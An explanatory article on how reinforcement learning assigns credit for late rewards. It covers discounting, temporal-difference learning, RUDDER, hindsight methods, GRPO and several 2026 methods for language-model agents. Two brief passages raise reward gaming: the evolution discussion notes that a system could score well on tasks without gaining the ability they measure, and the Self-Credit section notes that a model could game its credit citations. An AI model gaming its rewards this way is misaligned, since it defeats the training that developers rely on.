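# Training AI when the reward comes long after the action

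## The problem of late rewards

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that the actions that led to high scores become more likely. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists uses including strategy games, robotics, driving cars and steering balloons in the stratosphere. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

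The method works best when scores come quickly and often, but many tasks that people would like to give AI are scored only after a long delay. A business strategy can take years to succeed or fail, and a climate forecast for 2060 can't be scored until 2060. In January 2022, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, argued that this delay is a deep obstacle and may leave AI worse than people at long-term planning.

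### Policies, episodes and returns

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. In modern systems the rule is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the current situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the last reward, such as one game of chess. A reward is a number the system receives after an action. In chess, the simplest scheme gives 0 after every move except the last, then 1 for a win. The return is the total reward of an episode. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

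Later rewards often count for less than early ones. Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the return from step *t* onward as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead, so a policy that reaches the reward sooner scores slightly better. The same reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for about 0.00004, which is negligible. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

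One technical reason to discount rewards is that their sum can grow without limit if a task has no end, and a discount factor below 1 keeps it finite. Murphy also interprets discounting by $\gamma$ as assuming that the interaction has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, so the system in effect looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a discount factor of 0.95 means 20 steps, or two seconds. The same robot would need a factor of roughly 0.9999999997 to look ten years ahead. Where designers know the length of an episode in advance, they can set $\gamma = 1$. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also sets $\gamma = 1$ in its derivations, for simplicity.

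The exponents in this formula count steps, however long each step takes. If a system takes one action and the next event is a reward ten years later, the reward is one step away and is barely discounted. The discount factor is therefore a poor guide to how hard a slow task is to learn, since a ten-year wait can barely change the discounted reward and still make training impossible in practice.

The value function estimates the return still to come from a given situation, such as a chess position. Credit assignment means finding out which earlier actions caused a later reward.

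### How this differs from next-token prediction

Language models start with a different kind of training, next-token prediction. The model processes an existing text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its penalty depends on the probability it gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of $-\ln 0.25$, about 1.39, while a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 1,000 penalties, one for each prediction, and all of them are available immediately because the text already exists.

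Reinforcement learning can continue training the same network, but it grades the output differently. *Foundations of Large Language Models* treats each token as an action, the prompt plus the tokens so far as the situation, and the model's probabilities for the next token as the policy. If the model writes a 1,000-token solution and a checker marks the final answer wrong, that single grade applies to all 1,000 actions and doesn't show whether the error came at token 40 or token 900. An early mistake also affects everything the model writes afterwards, whereas in next-token prediction a bad guess leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

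### Four meanings of "long"

When people say that a task is too long for this kind of training, they can mean at least four different things.

Late rewards can mean that an episode contains many actions. Pignatelli and colleagues call the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome the "depth" of a problem, and point out that it has two different sources. Sometimes the early action leads to a reward only if the right later actions follow it. In a standard test task, for example, an agent has to pick up a key to open a door much later. In other cases the early action alone determines the outcome, but the result still comes late, and the learner has to ignore all the steps in between. In both cases depth is measured in steps, and a thousand steps may take less than a second in a fast simulator.

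A long feedback delay is a separate problem because it is measured in calendar time. Suppose a system needs 1,000 rounds of learning, each building on the results of the one before. The total wait is about 17 hours if each round's results take a minute to arrive, and 10,000 years if they take ten years. Running many episodes in parallel yields more results per round but does not shorten the round.

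Other causes can also affect the outcome after the action is taken. A good decision can end badly because of a recession, and a foolish one can turn out well. Pignatelli and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse delay with weak influence. Actions whose effects are merely delayed may still affect outcomes all the time. Influence is weak when, except in rare instances, the outcome is much the same whatever the system does, either because the environment is very random or because only a few sequences of actions reach the goal. Such an outcome is hard to learn from even if it arrives immediately.

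Finally, there may be few comparable cases. This matters most in combination with the other causes, because a learner reduces the effect of luck by averaging over cases. Suppose that good decisions of some kind raise the expected gain by 5 percentage points, while everything else makes the gains vary with a standard deviation of 50 points. The average of *n* independent cases has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{n}$ points, so it takes about 400 cases before the effect of good judgement is twice the noise. A stock picker might find that many comparable cases, but a finance minister won't.

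In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a rule that fits this division well. He argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily one can verify a solution. He lists five conditions, none of which concerns how much work went into the solution: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Requiring fast checks rules out long feedback delays. Requiring checks to track quality closely rules out outcomes that mostly reflect other causes, and requiring many simultaneous checks is close to requiring many cases.

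Wei's evidence is mainly the record of AI benchmarks, most of which were easy to check and have since been solved. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This rather weakens the evidence, because it means the record includes few slow-to-check tasks on which AI could have failed. His claim still seems right as a rule of thumb, and his reason for it, that quick checks allow many training updates with a lot of signal in each, does not depend on benchmarks.

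### A proof, an investment and a climate policy

The four meanings come apart in practice, as three tasks show.

| | A long proof, checked by computer | "Buy this share and hold it for ten years" | Advice on climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in an episode | up to billions | about a dozen | very many, over years |
| Feedback delay | machine time only | ten years | decades |
| Other causes at work | none | many | many |
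| Comparable cases | millions of other problems | thousands of other shares | one planet |

The proof column has a real example. In August 2026 a team of dozens of agents running on Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and about six billion tokens of output, and the proof was 13 million lines long. If each token counts as an action and the whole run as one episode, the episode had about six billion actions. The grade at the end was still quick and free of luck, because nothing outside a proof affects whether it is valid.

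Checking the complete proof takes a lot of computing. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician at Imperial College London who leads the human effort to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that on a 96-core machine this takes nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. But the agents could learn whether they were on track without waiting for the full compilation. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows the platform accepting individual theorems from the first day, with about 2,100 proved by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth.

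The Fermat run used an already trained model, so it is evidence about the shape of the feedback but not about training. AlphaProof, an earlier system that proved and disproved statements in Lean, does provide evidence about training. Google DeepMind (2024) trained it on millions of problems over weeks, using each verified proof to reinforce the model.

Mathematics also shows that feedback can be delayed partly because checking is slow. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's theorem to other mathematicians in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and the corrected proof appeared only in May 1995. A machine can now check a proof much faster than human readers if the proof is in the right form, so better checking can remove this kind of delay.

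A faster computer cannot shorten the wait for an investment's result. Writing "buy this share and hold it for ten years" takes a dozen tokens, and checking the result only requires looking up a price, but ten years must pass in between. In a similar example from Wei, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years. Both tasks do have plenty of cases. There are thousands of companies, and the results of investments from 2010 are already known.

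Carrying out advice on climate policy takes a great many decisions over many years. The effect on temperature shows up decades later, mixed with the effects of other countries' emissions, new technology, economic growth and occasional volcanic eruptions, and nobody can rerun the century with a different policy to compare. Past cases help much less than they do with shares, because no earlier government has faced a comparable situation and seen how it turned out. Researchers can use climate models to simulate other policies, but the models cover the physics far better than the politics.

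### The claim about evolution

The climate example came up in the 2022 exchange. A LessWrong user named redbird had asked for estimates of the total computation available to evolution, such as how many cell divisions there have been in four billion years of life and how many times cells have copied DNA into RNA. These figures interest people who forecast AI because they might put a ceiling on the computation needed to produce human-level intelligence. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines uses one such figure as an upper anchor.

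Another user, tailcalled, answered that the question left out the largest use of resources. Evolution had to deploy its designs in the real world and let their effects play out. A reasonable budget would cover a series of small tasks to challenge an AI's skills, tailcalled wrote, but a system could probably learn to score well on them without gaining the ability they were supposed to measure. The real world is harder to game because creatures in it also face "effects that take years or even decades to become relevant", which affect them as strongly as immediate ones do. In tailcalled's view, these hard-to-compute effects were the most important for the evolution of general intelligence.

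tailcalled argued that "AI might be much worse than us at long-term planning", because evolution selected us on very long chains of causal effects and we cannot train AI on such chains. tailcalled was replying to a commenter who had misread the earlier point and asked whether it meant AI would be much better than people at long-term planning. The commenter found that odd, given how hard it is to train AI for something like climate prediction.

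The whole exchange runs to a few short comments, and it dates from some ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory. But the argument is a natural one. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Natural selection acted on effects that took years or decades to appear, and did so about as strongly as on immediate effects.
2. That selection is where the human ability to plan over long spans comes from.
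3. Developers cannot train AI on comparably long chains of cause and effect.
4. AI cannot get the ability in some other way, for instance from early signs of the outcome, from practice on shorter tasks, or from what people have written about their own plans and how they turned out.

The first two claims are about biology, and the first could be true even if the second is false. Selection may well have acted on how many grandchildren a person had without producing anything that counts as planning, and most of people's ability to plan far ahead may come from learning and culture.

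The strength of the third premise depends on what "long" means. If a long chain is one with many actions, the premise looks weak, because in computer-checked mathematics an unambiguous grade can follow an enormous amount of work. The premise is much stronger for chains that take decades, and strongest when other causes make the outcome hard to interpret and there are few comparable cases.

The conclusion depends on a fourth premise that nobody in the exchange stated. Even if evolution needed decades of feedback to produce creatures that plan for decades, it is an open question whether a system that starts from what those creatures wrote needs the same.

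## Tracing a late reward back to the decisions behind it

When a single reward follows a thousand actions, a training algorithm needs a rule for which of them to make more likely. Marvin Minsky described this problem in 1961, as Pignatelli and colleagues recount, and researchers are still publishing new answers. Most build on the idea that an action deserves credit to the extent that it changed the expected outcome, and they differ mainly in how they estimate that change.

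### One reward shared by every action

Policy gradient methods are the simplest place to start. The algorithm runs some episodes with the current policy, then adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that should raise the average return. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write this direction as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

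Here $J$ is the average return, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that makes this action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the action was than what the policy usually does in that situation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

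With a single reward $R$ at the end of an episode, the crudest estimate of an action's advantage is $R - b$, where $b$ is the average return of recent episodes. Every action in the episode gets the same estimate. This is correct on average, because good actions turn up more often in episodes that end well, so over many episodes training raises their probability more than it lowers it. But in any single episode, an action's estimate mostly reflects the other actions.

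A small example shows how bad this gets. Suppose an episode consists of $T$ decisions, each with two options. One option adds 1 to the return, the other subtracts 1, and an untrained policy picks between them at random. The learner only sees the sum. To find out which option is better for the first decision, it can compare the average return of the episodes in which it chose one option with the average of the episodes in which it chose the other. The true difference is 2. The other $T-1$ decisions add noise with a variance of $T-1$ to every episode, so with $n$ episodes, split evenly, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

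$$\sqrt{\frac{T-1}{n/2} + \frac{T-1}{n/2}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{T-1}{n}}$$

The learner needs $n = 4(T-1)$ episodes for the true difference to equal two standard errors. That is 36 episodes for 10 decisions and about 4,000 for 1,000.

The policy gradient has the same noise. If each decision's log-odds are set by a separate parameter, the gradient estimate for that parameter from one episode has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of $(T-1)/4$, so it again takes $4(T-1)$ episodes for the mean to reach two standard errors. The learner can use the same episodes for every decision, so 1,000 decisions need about 4,000 episodes in total. But an estimate at two standard errors has about a 2% chance of having the wrong sign, so training would push about 23 of the 1,000 decisions in the wrong direction.

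This example is relatively easy because each decision counts separately. If success required the right choice in all ten decisions, a random policy would succeed about once in 1,024 episodes, and every failure would receive the same reward.

Now suppose the learner could see a running total. The total would change by exactly +1 or −1 at each decision, and trying each option once would settle the matter. Most tasks have no running total, but a good value function does the same job. Instead of using the final reward directly, the algorithm can estimate an action's advantage as

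$$A_t \approx r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimated return still to come from situation $s$. The action gets credit for its immediate reward plus any improvement in the outlook. In the example, $V$ would simply be the sum of the effects so far, and the noise from the other decisions would vanish. The hard part is now to learn $V$.

### Temporal-difference learning

The obvious way to learn a value function is to wait until each episode ends and then move every estimate towards the return that actually followed. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed an alternative, in which the learner moves each estimate towards the next estimate:

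$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error that served as an advantage above.

Sutton explains the idea with a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 40% on Thursday and 80% on Friday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday, then compares both forecasts with what happened. A temporal-difference learner can update on Friday, treating the increase of 40 percentage points as an error in Thursday's forecast. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises its forecast for days like that Thursday from 40% to 44%.

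Sutton proved that temporal-difference methods converge to correct predictions in special cases. He also argued that for most real-world prediction problems they need less memory and less peak computation than conventional methods and predict more accurately. The accuracy gain makes sense because Friday's forecast for Saturday averages over many past Fridays, so it is less noisy than the wet-or-dry outcome of a single Saturday.

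Updating each state's value toward the value of the next state only works if the next value is accurate, and at the start of training it isn't. Suppose a learner always passes through the same 1,000 states in order, with a reward of 1 at the end and all values starting at 0. In the first episode, only the last state's value changes, because only that state is next to the reward. When the learner passed through the second-to-last state, the value ahead of it was still 0, so that state gets its first update in the second episode. Information about the reward moves back one state per episode, and the first state's value stays at 0 until episode 1,000.

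Even then, the first state's value barely moves, because each update shifts a state's value only a fraction of the way towards its neighbour's. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the first state takes around 10,000 episodes to reach half its correct value. A learner that stores its episodes can avoid part of this delay by replaying them, and replaying them from the end backwards spreads the information much faster. Replay reduces the amount of new experience needed but requires more computation.

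Eligibility traces are the classic remedy. The learner keeps a number $e(s)$ for every state, which records how recently it visited that state. At each step it multiplies all the traces by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. It then applies the current temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ to all states at once, in proportion to their traces:

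$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,e_t(s)$$

A surprise at the end of an episode now changes the values of earlier states immediately. With $\lambda = 0$, the method reduces to the one-step rule, and with $\lambda = 1$, it amounts to waiting for the full return, with all its noise. Values in between carry the reward back faster than the one-step rule and with less noise than the full return. If $\lambda = 0.9$ and there is no discounting, a state ten steps before the reward gets 35% of the update, but a state a hundred steps before gets only about 0.003%. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used this method to train TD-Gammon, a program that played backgammon as well as human experts. Backgammon suits the method because games are short, take little compute to simulate and always end in a clear result.

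Discounting makes all of this easier. Pignatelli and colleagues note that each round of an exact version of the update shrinks the error in the estimates by a factor of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest error halves in at most 69 rounds. With $\gamma = 0.999$, that limit rises to 693. However, discounting also means that the learner solves a different problem from the one its designers care about. Since $0.99^{1000}$ is about 0.00004, a policy trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ should give up a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away for a reward of 0.0001 now. More training won't correct this, because it is the right choice under the discounted objective.

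### Redistributing the return

If the trouble with temporal-difference learning is that information has to pass through every state on the way back, one could try to skip the states in between. Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues took this route in 2019 with a method named RUDDER. They train a network with a memory to predict the final return from everything that has happened in the episode so far. They then replace the late reward with a series of earlier ones, each equal to the change in the prediction:

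$$r'_t = g(s_{0:t}, a_{0:t}) - g(s_{0:t-1}, a_{0:t-1})$$

where $g$ is the predicted final return after the first $t$ steps. Take the key-and-door task again, with a reward of 1 for opening the door. Suppose the network predicts 0.1 at the outset, 0.9 once the agent has the key and 1 when the door opens. Picking up the key then earns 0.8 on the spot, even if the door is 500 steps away. When the new rewards are added up, everything cancels except the final prediction. If that prediction equals the actual return, the total for the episode stays the same, and so does the best policy.

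The formula closely resembles a temporal-difference error, but RUDDER trains its predictor on complete episodes and their final returns, as in ordinary supervised learning. The predictor can therefore connect the key to the door without first learning the value of 500 situations in between.

A predictor that takes the whole episode as input can also account for all the decisions jointly, which helps with noise. In the example with $T$ decisions worth +1 or −1, the learner has $T$ unknown effects, and each episode supplies one equation. About $T$ episodes are enough to solve for them exactly, so 1,000 decisions take roughly 1,000 episodes instead of 4,000. This works because only the decisions affect the return. If outside causes also affect it, the learner has to average over cases again.

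Outside causes also distort the redistributed rewards. If a recession begins just after a manager hires someone, the predicted profit falls and RUDDER attributes the drop to the hiring decision. The temporal-difference error has the same weakness. Such bad luck averages out only over many episodes. The predictor may also rely on things that accompany success without causing it. And RUDDER can't start until it has finished episodes with different outcomes, since a network trained only on failures will predict failure throughout, leaving no changes in its predictions to use as rewards.

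### Hindsight credit assignment

Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues, also in 2019, proposed working backwards from the outcome. Their method compares two probabilities: how likely the policy was to take an action in some situation, and how likely it is to have taken that action given how the episode ended. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the expected return of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

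$$Q(s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} \; P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

where $h$ is the hindsight probability. The general formula adds a similar term for every later reward.

Suppose the agent picks up the key in 20% of all episodes and succeeds in 10% of them. It picked up the key in 80% of the successful episodes. The ratio for picking up the key is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so episodes with the key succeed 40% of the time. The ratio for leaving the key behind is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so episodes without it succeed 2.5% of the time. An action that makes no difference, such as looking at the wallpaper, is as common in successful episodes as in others. Its ratio is 1, and its advantage is zero however many such actions the episode contains.

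The method therefore measures an action's influence on the outcome directly, regardless of how many steps separate them. Its weak point is that $h$ must be estimated. The original version does this by training a second model on past episodes with supervised learning. The ratio also becomes unstable for actions that the policy rarely takes, because it divides by a small number. The method gives no estimate for actions that the policy never takes.

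### The same credit for every token

Developers of language-model agents mostly started again from the crude version. A value function for a language model is usually another network of similar size, and according to Tan and colleagues it costs a lot of memory, makes training less stable and is often badly off when rewards are rare and late. A popular alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and each episode gets the advantage

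$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the episode's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight episodes succeed with a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Every token in the two successful episodes then gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the six failures gets −0.58. A pointless detour in a successful episode gets +1.73 along with everything else, and a clever move in a failed one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

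In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that this gets worse as episodes grow, since one reward has to supervise more turns, each a round in which the model reasons, acts and gets a response. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks and found that researchers keep responding to uninformative final rewards by constructing signals for individual steps. Some train process reward models, which grade each step but typically need expensive human labels. Four methods from 2026 try to get step-level credit from the final reward alone.

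### Four refinements from 2026

Three of the four papers use the same two benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, with at most 50 steps per episode. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description, usually within 15 steps. The models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters.

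Tan and colleagues' HCAPO brings hindsight credit assignment to language models without training a second model. After an episode, the algorithm adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. Actions with a higher probability than the episode's average get more credit, and the others get less. This credit is a factor, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, that multiplies the final reward. The algorithm then normalizes the result and adds it to the GRPO advantage. The extra scoring takes about 8% of training time. On WebShop, HCAPO shortened the average episode from about 7.8 steps to 5.8, which suggests that the model learned to skip useless actions.

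Harutyunyan's ratio divides the hindsight probability of an action by its ordinary probability, whereas HCAPO's shortcut divides by the average hindsight score of the actions in the episode. A step the model would have taken anyway can therefore score well even if knowing the outcome makes it no more likely. The scores also undervalued preparation. The model rated the final cleaning action as useful but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the right place or opening a container first. Tan and colleagues partly fixed this by averaging each action's credit with that of the next action, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%.

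Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a way to compute the ratio without asking the model at all. By Bayes' rule, the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after taking the action divided by the chance of success before it. If every action leads to one definite next state, this is just

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability of success from a state and $s'$ is the next state. An action that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 has a ratio of 3. GraphHCA uses the logarithm, so this action gets a credit of 1.10, while one that halves the chance gets −0.69. The method has thus come back to value functions, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge: $\Phi$ is the value function of the policy, and the credit is its change on a logarithmic scale.

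To estimate $\Phi$, GraphHCA merges the eight episodes of a group into one graph in which identical states share a node. It assigns 1 to successful endings and 0 to failures, then works backwards, giving each earlier state 0.95 times the average value of its successors, weighted by how often the model moved to each. A failed episode can contribute because its early part may pass through states from which other episodes succeeded. The graph calculations take about 0.14 seconds per training iteration, compared with 184 seconds for generating the episodes.

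When Zhu and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.75 and then 0.55, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 93.3% and then 90.7%. At 0.55, any state eight or more steps from the goal has a value below the minimum that the algorithm can distinguish, so it treats all such states as equally unpromising.

GraphHCA depends on states repeating exactly. When only one action in the group starts from a given state, the algorithm has nothing to compare it with and falls back on the credit GRPO would assign. Repeated states are common in a simulated kitchen but rare on the open web. The derivation also assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, which rules out most tasks that involve chance.

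Self-Credit, which Yin and colleagues developed largely at Meta, is better suited to open-ended work. The tasks involve searching documents to answer difficult questions, with up to 100 turns per episode. When the record of an episode gets too long, the model writes a summary and lists the turns it considers decisive. These citations are the model's own guess about credit, and it could easily game them by citing everything, so the algorithm checks them against the other episodes in a group of 16. Two searches match if they returned largely the same documents. In a successful episode, a cited turn has its advantage multiplied by 1.5, or by 2.5 if at least two successful episodes cite a matching turn and no failed one does. If failed episodes also cite a matching turn, it gets no bonus. Early in training, turns cited by at least two failed episodes and no successful ones receive an extra penalty.

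On the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% with Self-Credit and 27.7% with GRPO. Some of that gain comes from the summaries, which keep the model's context manageable. A rival method with summaries but no special credit assignment scored 32.1%, so credit assignment accounts for perhaps 8 or 9 points. Giving the bonuses to random turns instead of cited ones lowered the score to 32.5%, which supports this estimate. However, the test set has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions, averaged over three runs.

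The fourth method, GACA, starts from the fact that both kinds of credit have flaws. Credit for the whole episode is crude, and credit for single steps rests on a handful of comparisons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes them in proportions that vary from step to step:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^{\text{episode}} + \lambda_t A^{\text{step}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1\}$$

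Here $\lambda_t$ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the $\lambda$ of eligibility traces, and $c_t$ measures how improbable the model's response was compared with its other responses in the episode. At an average step $c_t = 1$, so 75% of the weight goes to step-level credit. Step-level credit gets more weight where the model was unsure, on the reasoning that real choices between actions tend to occur there. A check on 64 situations from 32 tasks supports this. When the model answered again from the same situation, two answers led to different actions 18% of the time at steps with higher $c_t$ and 10% of the time at steps with lower $c_t$.

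### How large the gains are

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the smaller model's score first where there are two.

| Method | Benchmark | Parameters | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 1.5 and 7 billion | 72.8 and 77.6 | 87.0 and 91.4 |
| HCAPO | WebShop | 1.5 and 7 billion | 56.8 and 66.1 | 68.5 and 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | 1.5 and 7 billion | 71.1 and 73.4 | 95.7 and 96.9 |
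| GraphHCA | WebShop | 1.5 and 7 billion | 64.1 and 75.4 | 81.3 and 82.4 |
| GraphHCA | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 3 billion | 71.1 | 84.0 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 and 32 billion | 27.7 and 33.3 | 40.6 and 47.0 |
| GACA | ALFWorld | 1.5 and 7 billion | 72.8 and 77.6 | 96.9 and 98.2 |
| GACA | WebShop | 1.5 and 7 billion | 56.8 and 66.1 | 81.0 and 83.6 |

These comparisons depend partly on which GRPO scores serve as the baseline. The GRPO scores in the HCAPO and GACA rows come from an earlier paper, and on WebShop they are 7 to 9 points lower than those Zhu and colleagues report. With the larger model, Zhu and colleagues report 75.4% for plain GRPO, which is better than HCAPO's 73.8%, so HCAPO's advantage on WebShop may come entirely from a difference in training set-ups. On ALFWorld, the two sets of GRPO scores are within about four points of each other and the new methods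 gain 14 points or more, so a difference in set-ups is unlikely to account for the improvement.

GACA's headline results probably overstate its gain more than the other methods' results do theirs. For ALFWorld, the paper trained one model of each size and reported its best checkpoint. The smaller model trained for 300 updates, twice as many as in the HCAPO and GraphHCA experiments, and scored 92.2% after 150. The paper's ablation is a fairer comparison because it changed only the mixture of credit. Whole-episode credit alone, which is close to GRPO, reached 85.9%, a fixed half-and-half mixture reached 93.1%, and the adaptive mixture reached 96.9%. In this comparison, the adaptive mixture gained 11 points, compared with 24 in the headline results, and a plain average of the two kinds of credit achieved about 7 of those 11.

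Together, the results are good evidence that finer credit helps when an episode contains tens of actions. The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how much the leading labs' far larger models would gain.

### Long episodes that last only minutes

The benchmark episodes in these papers last minutes. Zhu and colleagues generated all the episodes for one training iteration in about three minutes, and a whole iteration in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, including the model update, took just over six. A search episode of at most 100 turns through a stored collection of documents also takes minutes. In these papers, a "long-horizon" task is one with many steps, and the papers have no bearing on delays of years.

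All four methods need the final reward before they can divide it up, as do RUDDER and the original form of hindsight credit assignment. HCAPO and GraphHCA each trained for 150 updates, and each update used fresh episodes from the latest version of the model. If every episode took ten years to produce its reward, 150 updates would take 1,500 years. GraphHCA matched GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the training steps, but at ten years per update that would still take about 500 years.

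Temporal-difference learning is a partial exception, because the learner can respond to a changed forecast before the outcome is known. This works well for Saturday's rain, since the forecaster has seen hundreds of Saturdays and knows how far to trust a Friday forecast. Someone who in 2030 revises a forecast for 2060 can pass the correction back to earlier decisions in the same way. But whether this improves those decisions depends on how good the 2030 forecast is, which the update rule doesn't measure.

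## How much one late reward can teach

A learner can't work out which actions led to success until it has succeeded at least once. Suppose a task takes $H$ steps, a policy gets each step right with probability 0.9, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The policy then succeeds with probability $0.9^H$, which is 35% for 10 steps and about 1 in 38,000 for 100 steps. At 100 steps, GRPO would almost always sample a group of failures and learn nothing from it.

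Exploration, the search for behaviour that earns a reward, is much easier when the policy is already good. A policy that is 95% reliable per step completes the 100-step task about once in 169 attempts, while one that is 99% reliable succeeds 37% of the time. This is a large part of why reinforcement learning can improve a capable language model on tasks where training from scratch would fail. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that any mistake ruins the attempt. A coding agent that runs its program and notices a bug can fix it.

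### Bits per episode

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a pass/fail reward can teach. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result, in bits, is

$$I(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt on average, the same as a fair coin toss, and it provides that much only when the success rate is 50%. The 10-step task above yields 0.93 bits per attempt, and the 100-step task yields about 0.0004 bits. Nearly all of the information in the 100-step task comes from the rare successes. A success would provide about 15 bits, whereas a failure provides almost none because it is expected.

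The formula gives an upper limit, because some of the surprise in a result can come from luck. Suppose again that a good investment decision raises the expected gain by 5 percentage points, while other factors give gains a standard deviation of 50 points. Half of the decisions are good, and the investor only learns whether each gain was above or below average. Each result carries one bit of information. But good decisions lead to above-average gains about 52% of the time and bad ones about 48%, so the result provides only about 0.001 bits about whether the decision was good. For rewards that come years late, this loss of information to luck may well matter more than the number of steps.

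### Ord's comparison with pre-training

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied this kind of calculation to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He starts with next-token prediction, or pre-training. Identifying the right token among roughly 100,000 possible ones takes about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits once it can also make good use of the preceding text. Ord takes 3 bits as typical of most of pre-training.

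As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, by its roughly $10^{13}$ training tokens, and gets 3 bits per token. The close match is probably partly luck, since a network need not fill its capacity, but the order of magnitude is plausible.

In reinforcement learning, the information per token depends on the length of the graded answers. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. A pass/fail grade therefore provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, such as software work that would take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens of output, so the grade provides less than 1 bit per million tokens. Pre-training provides 3 bits per token, which is at least 30,000 times more than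 the math problems and at least 3 million times more than the agent tasks.

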